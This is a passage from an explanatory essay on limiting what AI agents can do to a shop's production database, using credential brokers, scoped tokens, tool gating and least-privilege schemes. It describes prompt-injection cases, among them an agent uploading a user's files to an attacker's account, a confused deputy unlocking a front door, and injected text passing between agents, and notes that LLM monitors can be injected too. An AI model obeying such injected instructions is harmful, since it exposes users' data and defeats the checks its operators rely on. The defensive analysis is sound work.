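2. The pipeline applies the migration to a fresh scratch database and runs the tests. A rule written by the shop rejects any migration that drops a column the running version still reads, so the agent moves the drop to a later migration.
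3. An engineer reads the change and merges it. This is the best chance to notice that the backfill writes euros for the Swiss storefront.
4. The release job waits for a required reviewer, preferably someone other than the engineer who asked for the change.
5. After approval, the job backs up the database, logs in under a role called `shop_migrator` and applies the merged migration. It then releases the code from the same commit.

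The `shop_migrator` role owns the tables, so it could also delete the orders table. The pipeline protects the table by controlling which scripts run under that role. The role's password is stored only in the production environment's secrets, and the database can refuse the role's connections from outside the pipeline's network. The agent's own login works only on the scratch database.

The merge and the release approval are a form of Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys if a different person controls each. Both people also have to check the right files. The script that applies migrations is usually in the same repository, so a pull request could alter it to print the password, and someone reviewing a currency change might not expect an edit there. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* documents one precaution for agents that push changes, which is to open an issue for review whenever a change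 touches a protected file. The shop should protect its migration script and workflow files in a similar way.

### A read-only agent and a separate write job

In the pipeline above, the agent still needs a token to push a branch. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) opened to public preview in June, removes even that need. A developer writes instructions in ordinary language, and a compiler turns them into a series of jobs with fixed permissions. Typical uses are sorting issues, investigating failed builds and updating documentation.

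According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent's job can read the repository but can't write to it. To propose a pull request, the agent calls a tool that saves the proposal to a file. Later jobs start only when the agent has finished.

| Stage | Input | Permission to write | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Repository, issues and instructions | None | A file of proposed changes |
| Filters | The proposals | None | Proposals within set limits, with secrets removed |
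| Threat detection | The proposals, the code changes and the original prompt | None | Pass or fail |
| Write job | Proposals that passed | Only for the operation in question | The actual change |

The limits cover the kind and number of changes an agent can make. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists the permitted operations with a default maximum for each, such as one new pull request or three added labels per run. The agent can't redirect a pull request to another branch unless the configuration allows it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that an agent without secrets can still do harm, such as flooding a project's maintainers with pointless issues.

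The filters are ordinary code, but the threat detector is another language model, instructed to look for leaked secrets and malicious code. By default it uses the same AI engine as the agent. An injection that worked on the agent may therefore also work on the detector if the agent copies it into the proposal. Even when the detector is wrong, the write job's narrow permission still limits what the job can do.

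A team can also define write jobs of its own. GitHub's *Custom Safe Outputs* describes jobs that hold a secret and accept only declared inputs, and this is the closest match for the shop's migration. An illustration built from the documented fields might look like this:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
safe-outputs:
  jobs:
    apply-migration:
      description: "Apply one merged migration"
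      runs-on: ubuntu-latest
      inputs:
        environment:
          description: "Target environment"
          required: true
          type: choice
          options: ["staging", "production"]
        migration:
          description: "Number of a merged migration"
          required: true
          type: string
      steps:
        - name: Check and apply
          env:
            DATABASE_URL: "${{ secrets.MIGRATOR_URL }}"
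          run: /opt/shop/apply-merged-migration
```

The agent can call `apply-migration` as a tool with two arguments. The call records a request, and the job with the database login runs later. The list of options limits the first argument to two values. The second can be any text, so the shop's program must check that it names a migration on the main branch and refuse anything else.

The shop should give its reading tools their own login, which the database itself limits to reading. In one of GitHub's examples, the server that the agent uses for reading holds the same token as the job that writes, and a list of allowed tools keeps the server from writing. A mistake in that list could let the agent write.

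GitHub doesn't offer this system as a substitute for a release pipeline. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company distinguishes compiling and testing, which should work the same way every time, from more subjective work such as triage. A team with a working pipeline would do better to have the agent open pull requests and leave migrations to the pipeline.

### Testing whether a vault keeps the secret

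*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a commercial broker called Corvic Security Vault. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault, and they ran the tests in their own account on the platform on 27 September 2026. The agent's code names a connector, such as the one for GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that connector's address.

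One experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic statistics service. Code in the sandbox searched for credentials in environment variables, 12 usual file locations and the addresses where cloud machines can normally obtain a token. It also sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, to see whether the vault had attached a credential. In the other experiment, the code requested the logged-in user's details from GitHub without supplying a credential, and the request succeeded. Requests to echo services again came back without a credential, and OpenAI's service rejected a request as unauthenticated.

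The two experiments comprised 16 scored probes in seven categories, and all 16 had the result that Kenney and colleagues had specified beforehand. They scored whether a connector worked separately from whether it was secure, and they report that the FRED connector failed. The vault was set to send the FRED key in a header, but FRED expects it as part of the web address, so the service refused the request. Only the GitHub experiment therefore paired a successful login with a search for leaks.

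This is reasonable evidence that the vault, as configured that day, kept a GitHub credential away from the code that used it, but it can't establish a failure rate. The probes were a fixed set of checks, so they didn't measure what a manipulated agent would do with the connector. They also didn't cover redirects, access token renewal or an attacker-controlled destination.

The vendor rated eight threats out of 25, before and after adding the vault. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The rating for a connector with more permissions than it needs fell only from 20 to 15, because storing a token in a vault doesn't remove its write access. These ratings are the vendor's opinions, but it has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of its own product.

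### Hiding a secret and withholding an action

A broker can keep the database password secret and still delete the orders table if an agent requests the deletion and the policy allows it. Similarly, Anthropic's hosted service connects a repository's access token to the sandbox's copy of the code, so the agent can push changes without handling the token. This prevents the agent from leaking the token, but not from pushing bad code. *AI Identity* (2026) finds the same gap in OAuth 2.1, a standard for delegating access, which doesn't stop an attacker from steering a correctly authenticated agent to the wrong target.

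Anthropic found a similar gap in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent. Its network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's own servers, which the agent needs to work. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's key for those servers. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The network rules allowed the upload because the destination was approved, and the user's own credentials never leaked. Anthropic now treats approving a destination as allowing every function available there, and its repaired proxy accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

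For the shop, the result depends on how broad an operation the broker offers:

| What the agent tries to do | Broker that accepts any SQL | Broker that applies only merged migrations |
|---|---|---|
| Send the production password to an outsider | Fails, because the agent doesn't have it | Fails for the same reason |
| Delete the orders table | Succeeds | Fails, unless someone merged a migration that does this |
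| Test an unfinished migration on production by mistake | Succeeds | Fails |
| Write euros for the Swiss storefront | Succeeds | Succeeds, unless the reviewer noticed |

Supporters of brokers accept this and add checks on the action. Kenney and colleagues recommend that code outside the model check each request's destination, structure, volume and user, and that a person approve deletions and production changes. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping keys in hardware, using signed mandates to limit what the agent may do, and having a person approve individual actions. The records would link each action to the credential and to the person who authorised it.

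Narrowing the operations an agent can request probably helps more than writing cleverer rules. A policy gate has to work out what a script will do to judge arbitrary SQL, but for `migrate apply 112` it only has to check that migration 112 is on the main branch and has an approval. These checks won't catch a merged migration with the wrong currency for Switzerland, which a reviewer will notice only if they know the country uses francs and are still reading carefully.

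The shop's specialist is already close to this design. If neither agent can read the secrets of the server program behind the specialist's production tools, that program is a small broker. But in the broker design, code decides whether to act by checking for a merge and an approval, regardless of which agent asked. If the server instead applies whatever the specialist sends, a language model makes the decision. The shop should add the code's checks, which it can do without removing the specialist.

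### Repairs that need judgement

Supporters of the specialist agent have a good answer about migrations that fail halfway. Suppose the orders table is large, so the backfill fills in the currency 10,000 rows at a time and saves each batch. After 260 batches, another process holds a lock for too long and the job stops. PostgreSQL can undo a failed migration that ran as a single transaction, but these batches are already permanent. Someone has to find out which orders have a currency and whether new orders have arrived without one, then decide whether to resume or start again. The result of each query may change the next step.

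A read-only agent can investigate all this, but it can't try a repair and check the result. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, writes happen only at the end of a run. SSW, a consultancy, therefore advises developers in its guide *chain agentic workflows together* to put any step that depends on an earlier write into a separate workflow. If a repair takes three attempts, the shop needs three runs, and perhaps three approvals. A specialist with access to the database could repair one batch, inspect the rows and continue.

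The usual reply is to prepare for the failure. If the backfill changes only rows that have no currency yet, the fixed job can safely run again. The shop can add a few other named operations, such as resuming a backfill or releasing the previous version, and let an agent choose among them without seeing a password. Experiments by Yang and colleagues also give a reason not to hand an agent a database console at that moment, since the agents mostly turned to stronger tools after an ordinary one had failed.

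Named operations cover only the failures that someone foresaw. For any other failure, the team has to call an engineer who can log in, or let an agent run statements outside those operations, preferably only for that repair.

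## The case for granting authority only for the task at hand

A repair of that kind needs permissions that nobody would want an agent to keep. If the backfill stops after 260 batches, an agent may have to update rows in the orders table for half an hour, and then not again for months. A fixed role that includes this permission gives the agent too much access the rest of the time, but without it the agent can't make the repair. Supporters of task-scoped authority would issue the permission when the repair begins and let it expire when the repair ends.

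Fixed roles also tend to grow. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on agent identity describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job is only to read. When the job expands to fixing the problems it finds, the team grants more access than it meant to and moves on. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, whose needs are harder to predict.

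### An identity for each agent

A service must be able to tell an agent from its user before it can give the agent less access. If both of the shop's agents log in as the engineer, the database log will show that the engineer dropped the storefront column, no matter who did it. Microsoft therefore recommends a separate identity for each agent, with a named owner and a written purpose. When several agents share one secret, investigators can't tell which of them acted, and revoking the secret is slow and incomplete.

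An agent's identity should last, but in Microsoft's scheme the role, token or approval attached to it expires. The agent has a minimal role most of the time, receives more authority for a particular workflow and returns to the minimal role when the workflow ends. Each role should cover a small unit of work, with separate roles for reading and writing. The agent should see only approved tools, and every service it calls should check its permissions again rather than rely on the main agent's check.

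For each action, Microsoft wants the log to record:

- the agent's identity, the role it used and the scope in force;
- the resource and the action taken;
- the user on whose behalf the agent acted, if there was one;
- the time, and an identifier that links the main agent's request to the tool call and its effect.

The entry about the user is easy to get wrong because an agent may act under its own identity, under permissions delegated by a user, or under a mixture of the two. Microsoft warns that if a team hasn't decided beforehand which applies, an investigation can stall even with complete logs, because they don't show who authorised the action.

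### A token for one migration

With separate identities, the shop can issue a token that allows one agent to do one thing. The usual format is a JSON Web Token, a signed list of statements called claims. An illustration for the currency change:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-authorization-server",
  "sub": "engineer-17",
  "act": { "sub": "production-release" },
  "aud": "shop-production-tools",
  "task": "currency-column",
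  "action": "migrate.apply",
  "resource": "production/orders-db",
  "migration": "112",
  "iat": 1791370800,
  "exp": 1791371400,
  "jti": "7f3c-0112"
}
```

The token allows the `production-release` specialist, acting for engineer 17, to apply migration 112 to the production orders database. Only the program named in `aud` should accept it. The times in `iat` and `exp` are 600 seconds apart, so the token lasts ten minutes. The identifier in `jti` lets the program refuse a second use. The shop could add a fingerprint of the migration file, so that the token wouldn't work if someone edited the file after approval.

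PostgreSQL has no permission specific to applying migration 112, so the program behind the specialist's production tools must keep the database login, check the token and run the migration itself. It should check the token's expiry time only at the start. If it checked before every batch, a two-hour backfill would stop when its ten-minute token expired, leaving the table partly filled.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested how much such limits help. The experiment used five small open models and 128 tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with a malicious instruction planted in material the model had to read. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's next request once and replayed it under different tokens, so any difference in outcome came from the token.

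With a broad token, the service carried out a harmful request after 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. With tokens limited to the task's actions and resources, it carried out no harmful requests and refused no permitted ones. The models were misled just as much in both cases. They made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, and 1,649 of those succeeded with the broad token.

The zero is limited evidence because Hagverdiyev wrote the scopes by hand and the attacks attempted actions or targeted resources outside them. In a smaller trial on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with a broad token and in none of 24 with a narrow one. But this trial provides little evidence about whether narrow tokens interfere with useful work, because the runs covered only six different tasks and, under attack, the models finished the user's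 task in just five of the 24 runs with the broad token and six of the 24 with the narrow one.

An ordinary token works for anyone who copies it. Hagverdiyev also built a version tied to a private key, which the sender must use to sign each request. It handled all eight prepared cases correctly, including a stolen token without the key and a replayed signature. For the shop, this would stop the main agent from using a token it found in the specialist's output.

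### Recording who acts for whom

An agent can get a narrow token by exchanging another one for it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard also known as RFC 8693, defines how a program presents a token to an authorization server and requests a different one. If the new token uses impersonation, the receiving service sees only the user; if it uses delegation, the service also sees the program acting for them. The shop's token uses delegation, with `sub` naming the engineer and `act` naming the specialist.

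This token doesn't name the main agent, although that agent wrote the request. The format allows a second `act` inside the first to record an earlier actor. However, an IETF draft notes that earlier actors are "informational only" under RFC 8693, so a service shouldn't base a decision on them. A list of actors also doesn't prove that those exchanges happened in that order unless each step is signed separately.

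*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and check the path, which differ in how much of it each service can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) aims to make different kinds of token describe an agent and its user consistently. Both are still drafts, so the shop should base its decisions on the engineer and the specialist, and use its own logs to trace the main agent's part.

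### Tools for one step at a time

A token limits what a service will accept. The runtime can also limit which tools an agent has at each step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends having a planner write the full list of steps before any agent reads outside material. An executor then carries out each step with only the tool that step needs. If the plan is to add up a cost and email the result, the executor has no email tool while it is calculating.

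In the shop, an executor taking the backup would have the snapshot command but no migration runner. An instruction hidden in the command's output couldn't add a step to the plan, though it could corrupt data that a later step uses. But the plan has to be written in advance, and nobody can list the steps for repairing a half-finished backfill before looking at the table. A new plan written afterwards may be influenced by whatever the agent read there.

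AgenTRIM doesn't need a plan. Betser, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTRIM*, first run the agent in a controlled setting to find out which tools it really has and what they do. By default, the system labels tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. Then, at each step, the agent proposes tool calls and the runtime applies a simple rule:

| The agent proposes | Tools available in that step |
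|---|---|
| Only low-risk tools | All low-risk tools |
| Only high-risk tools | Just the ones proposed |
| A mixture | All low-risk tools, with the high-risk calls put off |

This rule wouldn't stop a deceived agent that proposed only to delete the orders table. To catch such cases, a language model acting as judge approves or rejects each high-risk call. The judge sees a short summary of the task's progress but none of the agent's reasoning. Another model writes the summary from the user's request, the calls made so far and their results, so text injected into a result might still reach the judge in some form.

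Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 629 versions with injected instructions. Attacks succeeded less often against AgenTRIM than against the benchmark's own defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did unprotected. Removing either the judge or the progress summary, which support the filter rule, let more attacks through. The protected agent took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much as the unprotected one.

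### Causal gating

A stricter method uses ordinary code to decide whether a dangerous tool should be visible at all. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call it risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a contract listing the facts it needs, the facts it establishes, its risk level and any facts that count as authorisation. For the migration runner, these last might be "backup complete" and "release approved". Before each action, the program does the following:

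1. If the goal has been reached, it shows no tools.
2. Otherwise, it searches for the chain of tools with the lowest score that leads to the goal.
3. It takes the tools on that chain that could run next.
4. It removes any medium-risk or high-risk tool whose authorisation facts are missing.
5. If no tool is left, it shows the least risky trusted tool that can establish a missing fact. If there isn't one, it stops and asks for outside help.

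A chain's score is the sum of its tools' costs plus λ (lambda) times the sum of their risks, where low risk counts as 0, medium as 1 and high as 4. A higher λ means the operator will accept a longer detour to avoid a dangerous tool. When λ is 0, the program takes the shortest chain. If every tool costs 1 and a safe chain is five steps longer than a chain with one high-risk tool, the two scores are equal when λ is 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25.

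Iyer and Suresh Babu built a benchmark of 182 tasks with about 100 simulated tools, and attempted 240 attacks on 80 of the tasks. Their test agent was a simple program that followed every injected instruction if the tool it called for was visible to the agent.

| Tools shown | Tasks completed | Medium- or high-risk tools visible per step | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 26.00 | 100% |
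| Ten best keyword matches | 100% | 2.66 | 100% |
| Those able to run now | 100% | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next on the shortest route, ignoring risk | 100% | 0.20 | 25% |
| Causal gating, λ = 0.5 | 89% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Causal gating, λ = 2 | 100% | 0.18 | 0% |

At the lower setting, the search still selected dangerous shortcuts. The gate then blocked them, and half the tasks that needed a high-risk action failed. A badly chosen setting caused these false denials, and an operator would have to run real tasks to discover the problem.

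The researchers then replaced the test program with seven language models. For every model, the attack rate was 25% without the risk check and 0% with it. Identical rates are odd for models of such different ability. Where the service allowed it, the set-up forced a model to pick a tool, so a model shown only the dangerous shortcut may have had no way to decline. The result confirms that an agent can't call a hidden tool, but it is little evidence of how the models would behave if they were free to refuse.

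The method also depends on where the authorisation facts come from. When Iyer and Suresh Babu let injected text set those facts, attacks again worked 25% of the time. Some of the benchmark's own facts are also weak: reading an email is enough to mark its deletion as "approved". For the shop, "release approved" should come from the pipeline's record of a reviewer's decision, never from an agent's summary of a conversation.

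### Elastic least privilege

Causal gating doesn't limit how much authority an agent accumulates over time. Elastic least privilege, proposed by Parkinson and colleagues, does. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily get more, up to a limit set by its owner. Some combinations are forbidden altogether. The main one comes from the "rule of two", under which a session may not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something.

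The agent pays for borrowed permissions by the minute, from a budget that refills slowly. The cost per minute is

*cost = s × Σ (h × w)*

where the sum covers every borrowed permission. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, so a burst of requests quickly becomes expensive. The multiplier *s* depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 once the session has one of the three properties and 3 once it has two, and the system refuses the third.

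Parkinson and colleagues give the example of an agent fixing a failing build in a public repository. The agent borrows read access at 1.5 units a minute, then adds write access after six minutes. This moves the session closer to the ceiling and raises the total rate to about 14 units a minute. The agent gives both permissions back after another six minutes, having used 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

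In another example, an injected instruction tells an agent to collect private code and publish it. The budget lets the agent borrow access to eight private repositories but not a ninth. The owner then gets one alert about 22 private repositories, although the task was to summarize public issues. The ceiling blocks the attempt to publish because the session has already read both strangers' text and private code. This block remains after the agent loses access to the repositories, since a session keeps its properties until its context is discarded.

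These examples come from a simulation whose parameters, Parkinson and colleagues say, were chosen for illustration. Nobody has shown that a language model would choose cheaper permissions because it can see the price. The budget limits the agent whatever the model chooses, but only loosely. An agent that starts with 600 units and gets 5 more each minute can spend up to 900 in an hour. At the lowest possible price, that is enough for write access to five repositories for the whole hour. An agent can leak a file or drop a column in seconds, so most of the protection comes from the ceiling.

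### Checking a call against the user's request

Even a narrow permission may cover far more than the user asked for. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to transfer $100 to Bob. A bank that uses OAuth, the common standard for delegated access, can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, so the permission would cover any amount to anyone. Finer scopes don't solve this, because some values don't exist when the user gives permission. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a bank balance, the amount depends on what the balance turns out to be.

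Their system, PAuth, sends the user's signed request to every service involved. A language model at each service translates the request into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary code then extracts the part that leads to that service's own action, along with any conditions. The shop's production server might end up with this:

```
let backup = cloud.snapshot("orders-db")
assert backup.complete
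database.apply_migration(112)
```

When the agent asks for the migration, it has to include an "envelope" containing the backup's result, a description of how the result was produced and the cloud provider's signature. The server checks the signature and compares the call with its own program, so an agent can't invent a backup or substitute migration 113. If a call doesn't match, the server asks the user about that specific call.

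Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that departed from a task by changing a value, using another tool or skipping a condition. All 634 calls led to a question for the user. All 100 tasks went through without a question when the researchers had rewritten them to be complete and unambiguous, compared with 71 in the original wording. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038, depending on the model, and each service pays this separately.

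PAuth assumes that the user checks the request carefully and that the service's model translates it correctly. Sharma and colleagues expect most translation errors to cause extra questions, since a wrong program would rarely happen to match an attacker's call. Every service must also see the text of the request. A service that doesn't support PAuth can sit behind a proxy, but the protection then depends on the proxy. The restricted language has no step for judgement, so each improvised step in repairing the backfill would probably lead to another question. If the migration writes euros for the Swiss storefront, PAuth will apply it as requested.

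### Where the specialist's authority comes from

Task-scoped authority usually follows the rule of attenuation, under which an agent can pass on only authority it already has. This conflicts with the specialist design, because the main agent has no production access to pass on. The design can follow the rule only if the specialist gets its authority from another source. Surapani and colleagues allow for this, noting that delegation paths can branch and merge. The specialist then receives the request from the main agent and permission from the operator or the user.

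Suppose the shop, as operator, registers the specialist agent `production-release` with its authorization server, under a rule that the agent may receive a ten-minute token for any migration that has been merged and approved. When the main agent asks for migration 112, the specialist requests a token in its own name. The server checks that the migration has been merged and approved, then issues the token. This works at night with nobody present, and the main agent never holds the token.

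The drawback is that the engineer's own permissions don't matter. A new employee without permission to change production could ask the main agent for a migration, and the specialist would apply it using its own permissions. Hardy's compiler overwrote the bills in the same way. The shop can prevent such unauthorized migrations by having the authorization server also check who started the session.

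If the engineer supplies the permission instead, the main agent's request prompts the authorization server to show the engineer a page outside the conversation. The page names the migration, the database and the ten-minute limit. Once the engineer approves, the server sends the token straight to the specialist's production program. Attenuation holds because the engineer has the right to change production and passes on only a small part of it. But the engineer has to be available, and may approve the request without reading it. Parkinson and colleagues advise writing the explanation on such a page from facts that the token issuer holds, because a deceived agent could make its own description of the request sound routine.

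| | Operator's grant | Engineer's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the right | A rule for `production-release` | The engineer's own access to production |
| Names in the token | `sub` is the specialist | `sub` is the engineer, `act` is the specialist |
| Works unattended | Yes | Only with approval in advance |
| Main weakness | The specialist may act for someone who lacks the right | The engineer may approve carelessly |

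The shop would do best to require both the operator's rule and the engineer's approval for production changes. The rule would limit the authority the specialist can ever receive, and the engineer would approve one action within that limit.

Under elastic least privilege, agents that call one another share a budget and a record of what they have read. If the main agent reads a forum post, the specialist it calls also counts as having read untrusted text. The specialist could still apply a migration, which counts as a change, as long as neither agent had read sensitive data. If either had read customers' orders, the ceiling would block the migration, however little the specialist itself had read. The engineer would have to start a separate session for the release, in which no tool returned customer records.

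### Turning a request into a scope

Each of these designs needs someone or something to decide what a task requires. Hagverdiyev wrote the scopes for the experiment, and Iyer and Suresh Babu the tool contracts for theirs. AgenTRIM leaves the decision on high-risk calls to a language model, and PAuth has a model translate a request the user has checked. The good test results therefore mainly show that software can enforce a correct scope. Finding the correct scope for an ordinary request is harder, and only PAuth's result of 71 out of 100 comes close to measuring it.

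The shop's engineer asked for the currency to be stored directly, without mentioning production, a backup or the storefront column, and migration 112 didn't exist yet. A scope based on that request would be either a guess or too vague to limit anything. If the main agent works out the scope later, an attacker could claim, in text injected into the issue report or the forum post, that the change also requires the customers table, and the agent might include that table in its request. The authorization server would then issue a valid, short-lived token for the attacker's purpose.

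A reviewed migration avoids much of this difficulty. Once an engineer has merged migration 112, the file shows which tables it changes, and the server can set the scope from the file without consulting any agent. The shop should therefore issue the token only after the merge. The half-finished backfill has no reviewed file yet, so the engineer would have to approve a scope for the repair, such as permission for 30 minutes to update the currency column in rows where it is empty.

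Scopes that are too narrow also cause problems. According to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026), short-lived, limited tokens require systems to manage them, complicate workflows and make the agent less independent. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, the model Mistral 7B continued safely after only about 54% of refusals under the simplest narrow token, while Qwen3 4B always did. If the shop's repair turned out to need an index change too, the specialist would have to stop and ask again while customers were placing orders. The engineer could avoid the interruption by approving a wider scope at the start, but the agent would then have permissions that the repair may never need.

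## Can an agent get a withheld tool used by asking another agent?

The shop's main agent has no migration runner, but it can send requests to a specialist agent that has one. The main objection to this design is that if the specialist carries out every request, an instruction hidden in a forum post can still reach the production database by passing through one more agent.

An agent's tool list doesn't show what it can get done by asking other agents, so comparing tool lists isn't enough to tell whether it can get a withheld tool used. The literature on capability security, particularly Mark Miller's work, distinguishes a program's permissions, which are the access it holds itself, from its authority, which also includes the effects it can cause through other programs. An agent's effective authority is therefore its own tools plus every tool that an agent it can call will run at its request.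 This extends along the whole agent graph, so if the specialist can call a third agent, that agent's tools may count too.

### Counting what the main agent can reach

Suppose the main agent has 12 tools, such as a file editor and a web reader, and the specialist has three others: the snapshot command, the migration runner and the deployment command. If the specialist carries out any request the main agent makes in ordinary language, the main agent can in effect use all 15 tools, just as it could if it held them all itself.

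A specialist agent that only sometimes refuses bad requests gives little protection against repeated attempts. If it refused nine in ten, and each attempt were independent, an attacker with ten attempts would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse the same wording every time, but an attacker can change the wording. It is safer to assume that an agent can reach a tool through another agent unless code prevents the call.

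The shop can reduce the main agent's effective authority by narrowing what it can ask for:

| What the main agent can request | Tools within its reach | What it can do to production on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, in free text | 15 | Run any script and release any version |
| Three named operations: back up, migrate, release | 15 | The same, because it can write the migration file itself |
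| Those operations, but only for an approved file identified by its hash (a fingerprint of its contents), and the code reviewed with it | 15 | Choose when to back up, apply migration 112 and release its code |
| The same, but only on staging, a copy of the live system used for rehearsals | 12, plus 3 that work only on staging | Nothing through the specialist |
| Staging freely, and production after an engineer approves each call | 12, plus 3 on staging and 3 that need a person in production | Nothing through the specialist |

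Three rows have the same 15 tools, but the possible damage falls sharply across them, so the shop should count effects as well as tools. The row with named operations is less safe than it sounds, because the main agent writes the files that the runner applies, and one of those files could delete the orders table. Even when a file has been approved, the main agent chooses when to apply it, so it could break the old code by applying migration 112 an hour before the release.

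The shop has to enforce these limits in the server program behind the production tools, because the specialist model can ignore a list of permitted operations in its instructions. But that program could apply the same limits to the main agent directly, which would give the main agent the same effective authority with or without a specialist, so supporters of credential brokers can fairly question why the specialist is needed. The specialist still reads less outside text than the main agent, has its own approval prompts, and may notice a bad request that the limits allow. Experiments are needed to determine how much these advantages matter.

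### How permissions combine across a graph

The shop can do this count by hand, but a company with fifty agents needs a method. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes one based on "effective autonomy", which is close to effective authority:

*E(U) = A(U) ∪ A(V₁) ∪ A(V₂) ∪ …*

Here A(U) is the set of actions assigned to agent U, and V₁, V₂ and so on are all the agents that U can influence, directly or through others.

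To decide which influences matter, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, from the whole company down to individual systems. The distance between actions on two different resources is

*d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)*

where D is the depth of the smallest unit containing both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two agents can be linked if one writes to something the other reads, or if they communicate directly. The link enters the graph if the greatest distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold chosen by the company.

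In Parisel's worked example, one agent writes to a rate feed and a queue, both in the finance department. These two actions are about 0.055 apart. A second agent reads the queue and can also read a software signing key in engineering. Once the first agent's effective autonomy includes the second agent's actions, its span roughly quadruples to about 0.219, although nobody has changed its permissions.

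Parisel treats direct communication as two-way because a reply, such as the specialist's report to the main agent, can carry injected text. If the link between the shop's two agents meets the threshold, each agent's effective autonomy includes the other's tools, so both have 15.

No experiment supports the theory, and a company has to supply the thresholds, sensitivity labels and rules. The theory also counts every action of a reachable agent, whatever the interface between the two agents, so it can't distinguish a specialist that obeys free text from one that accepts only approved files. The distance between reading the orders table and deleting it is zero, because both actions concern the same resource. The shop can use the measure to find paths that someone should inspect, but not to judge how dangerous they are.

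Checking actions one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey and Jain (2026) tested nine language models on pairs of runs that broke a company-wide policy only when combined. The models almost always approved the actions when evaluating them separately, but flagged the violation when given both runs together. Surapani and colleagues name limits on accumulated authority as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

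### Attacks that pass between agents

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define privilege escalation as any action beyond the smallest set that the user's request needs. They distinguish five routes:

- a malicious user's own prompt
- injected text in a tool's result
- injected text in a document database that the agent searches
- a request from another agent, which makes the receiving agent a confused deputy
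- misuse of tools by an agent from an untrusted source.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated the confused deputy problem with a home assistant. A search agent from an outside supplier had no tool for unlocking doors, but it asked the trusted agent that controlled the locks to open the front door, and the trusted agent did so. Retrieved text could also manipulate a non-malicious search agent into making the same request. Similar attacks worked on other agent frameworks, though Ji and colleagues present them as demonstrations and give no success rates.

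The SEAgent defence uses mandatory access control, so fixed rules apply whatever the agents decide. It records each flow of information in a graph and labels tools, agents and databases by sensitivity, trustworthiness and similar traits. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the path that led to it against the rules. One rule blocks any path from an untrusted agent to a tool rated above low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them. Another blocks significant changes that follow unfiltered text from outside.

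On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against an earlier isolation system and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues also used InjecAgent, another injection benchmark, which they extended to cover poisoned document databases. On that benchmark, 7% to 80% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of attack, and none succeeded against SEAgent.

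These results are weaker evidence about requests between agents. For confused deputies, Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark and relied on the front-door case, which SEAgent blocked. They also ran travel and mortgage scenarios with several agents, but only to measure performance and cost, with the rules switched off. Their tests therefore don't show how often the rules would wrongly deny requests between agents. The shop might soon run into such a denial, because its main agent reads a forum post and later asks for a migration, and SEAgent refuses that kind of path. SEAgent clears its graph after each round of conversation, so the engineer could start the release in a new round that didn't draw on the forum post.

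*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that injected tool results could steer other agents, though less effectively than a hostile agent could. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured such attacks on a larger scale. They divided the tools in each part of AgentDojo among two to four specialists, added a main agent to call them, and tested how well CaMeL, an existing single-agent defence, worked in this arrangement.

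In CaMeL, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the task. A separate model processes outside text but can't call tools. Injected text may change the contents of a message, but it can't add a step to the program.

This protection can fail when one agent sends a request to another. The main agent's program may paste text from a database into its request to an email specialist, even though the main agent's planning model never reads that text. The specialist treats the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planning model reads the injected text and may add a step to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They also prove that, under broad assumptions about what users can request, protecting each agent separately can't guarantee a multi-agent system's safety if any tool returns untrusted text.

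They ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement:

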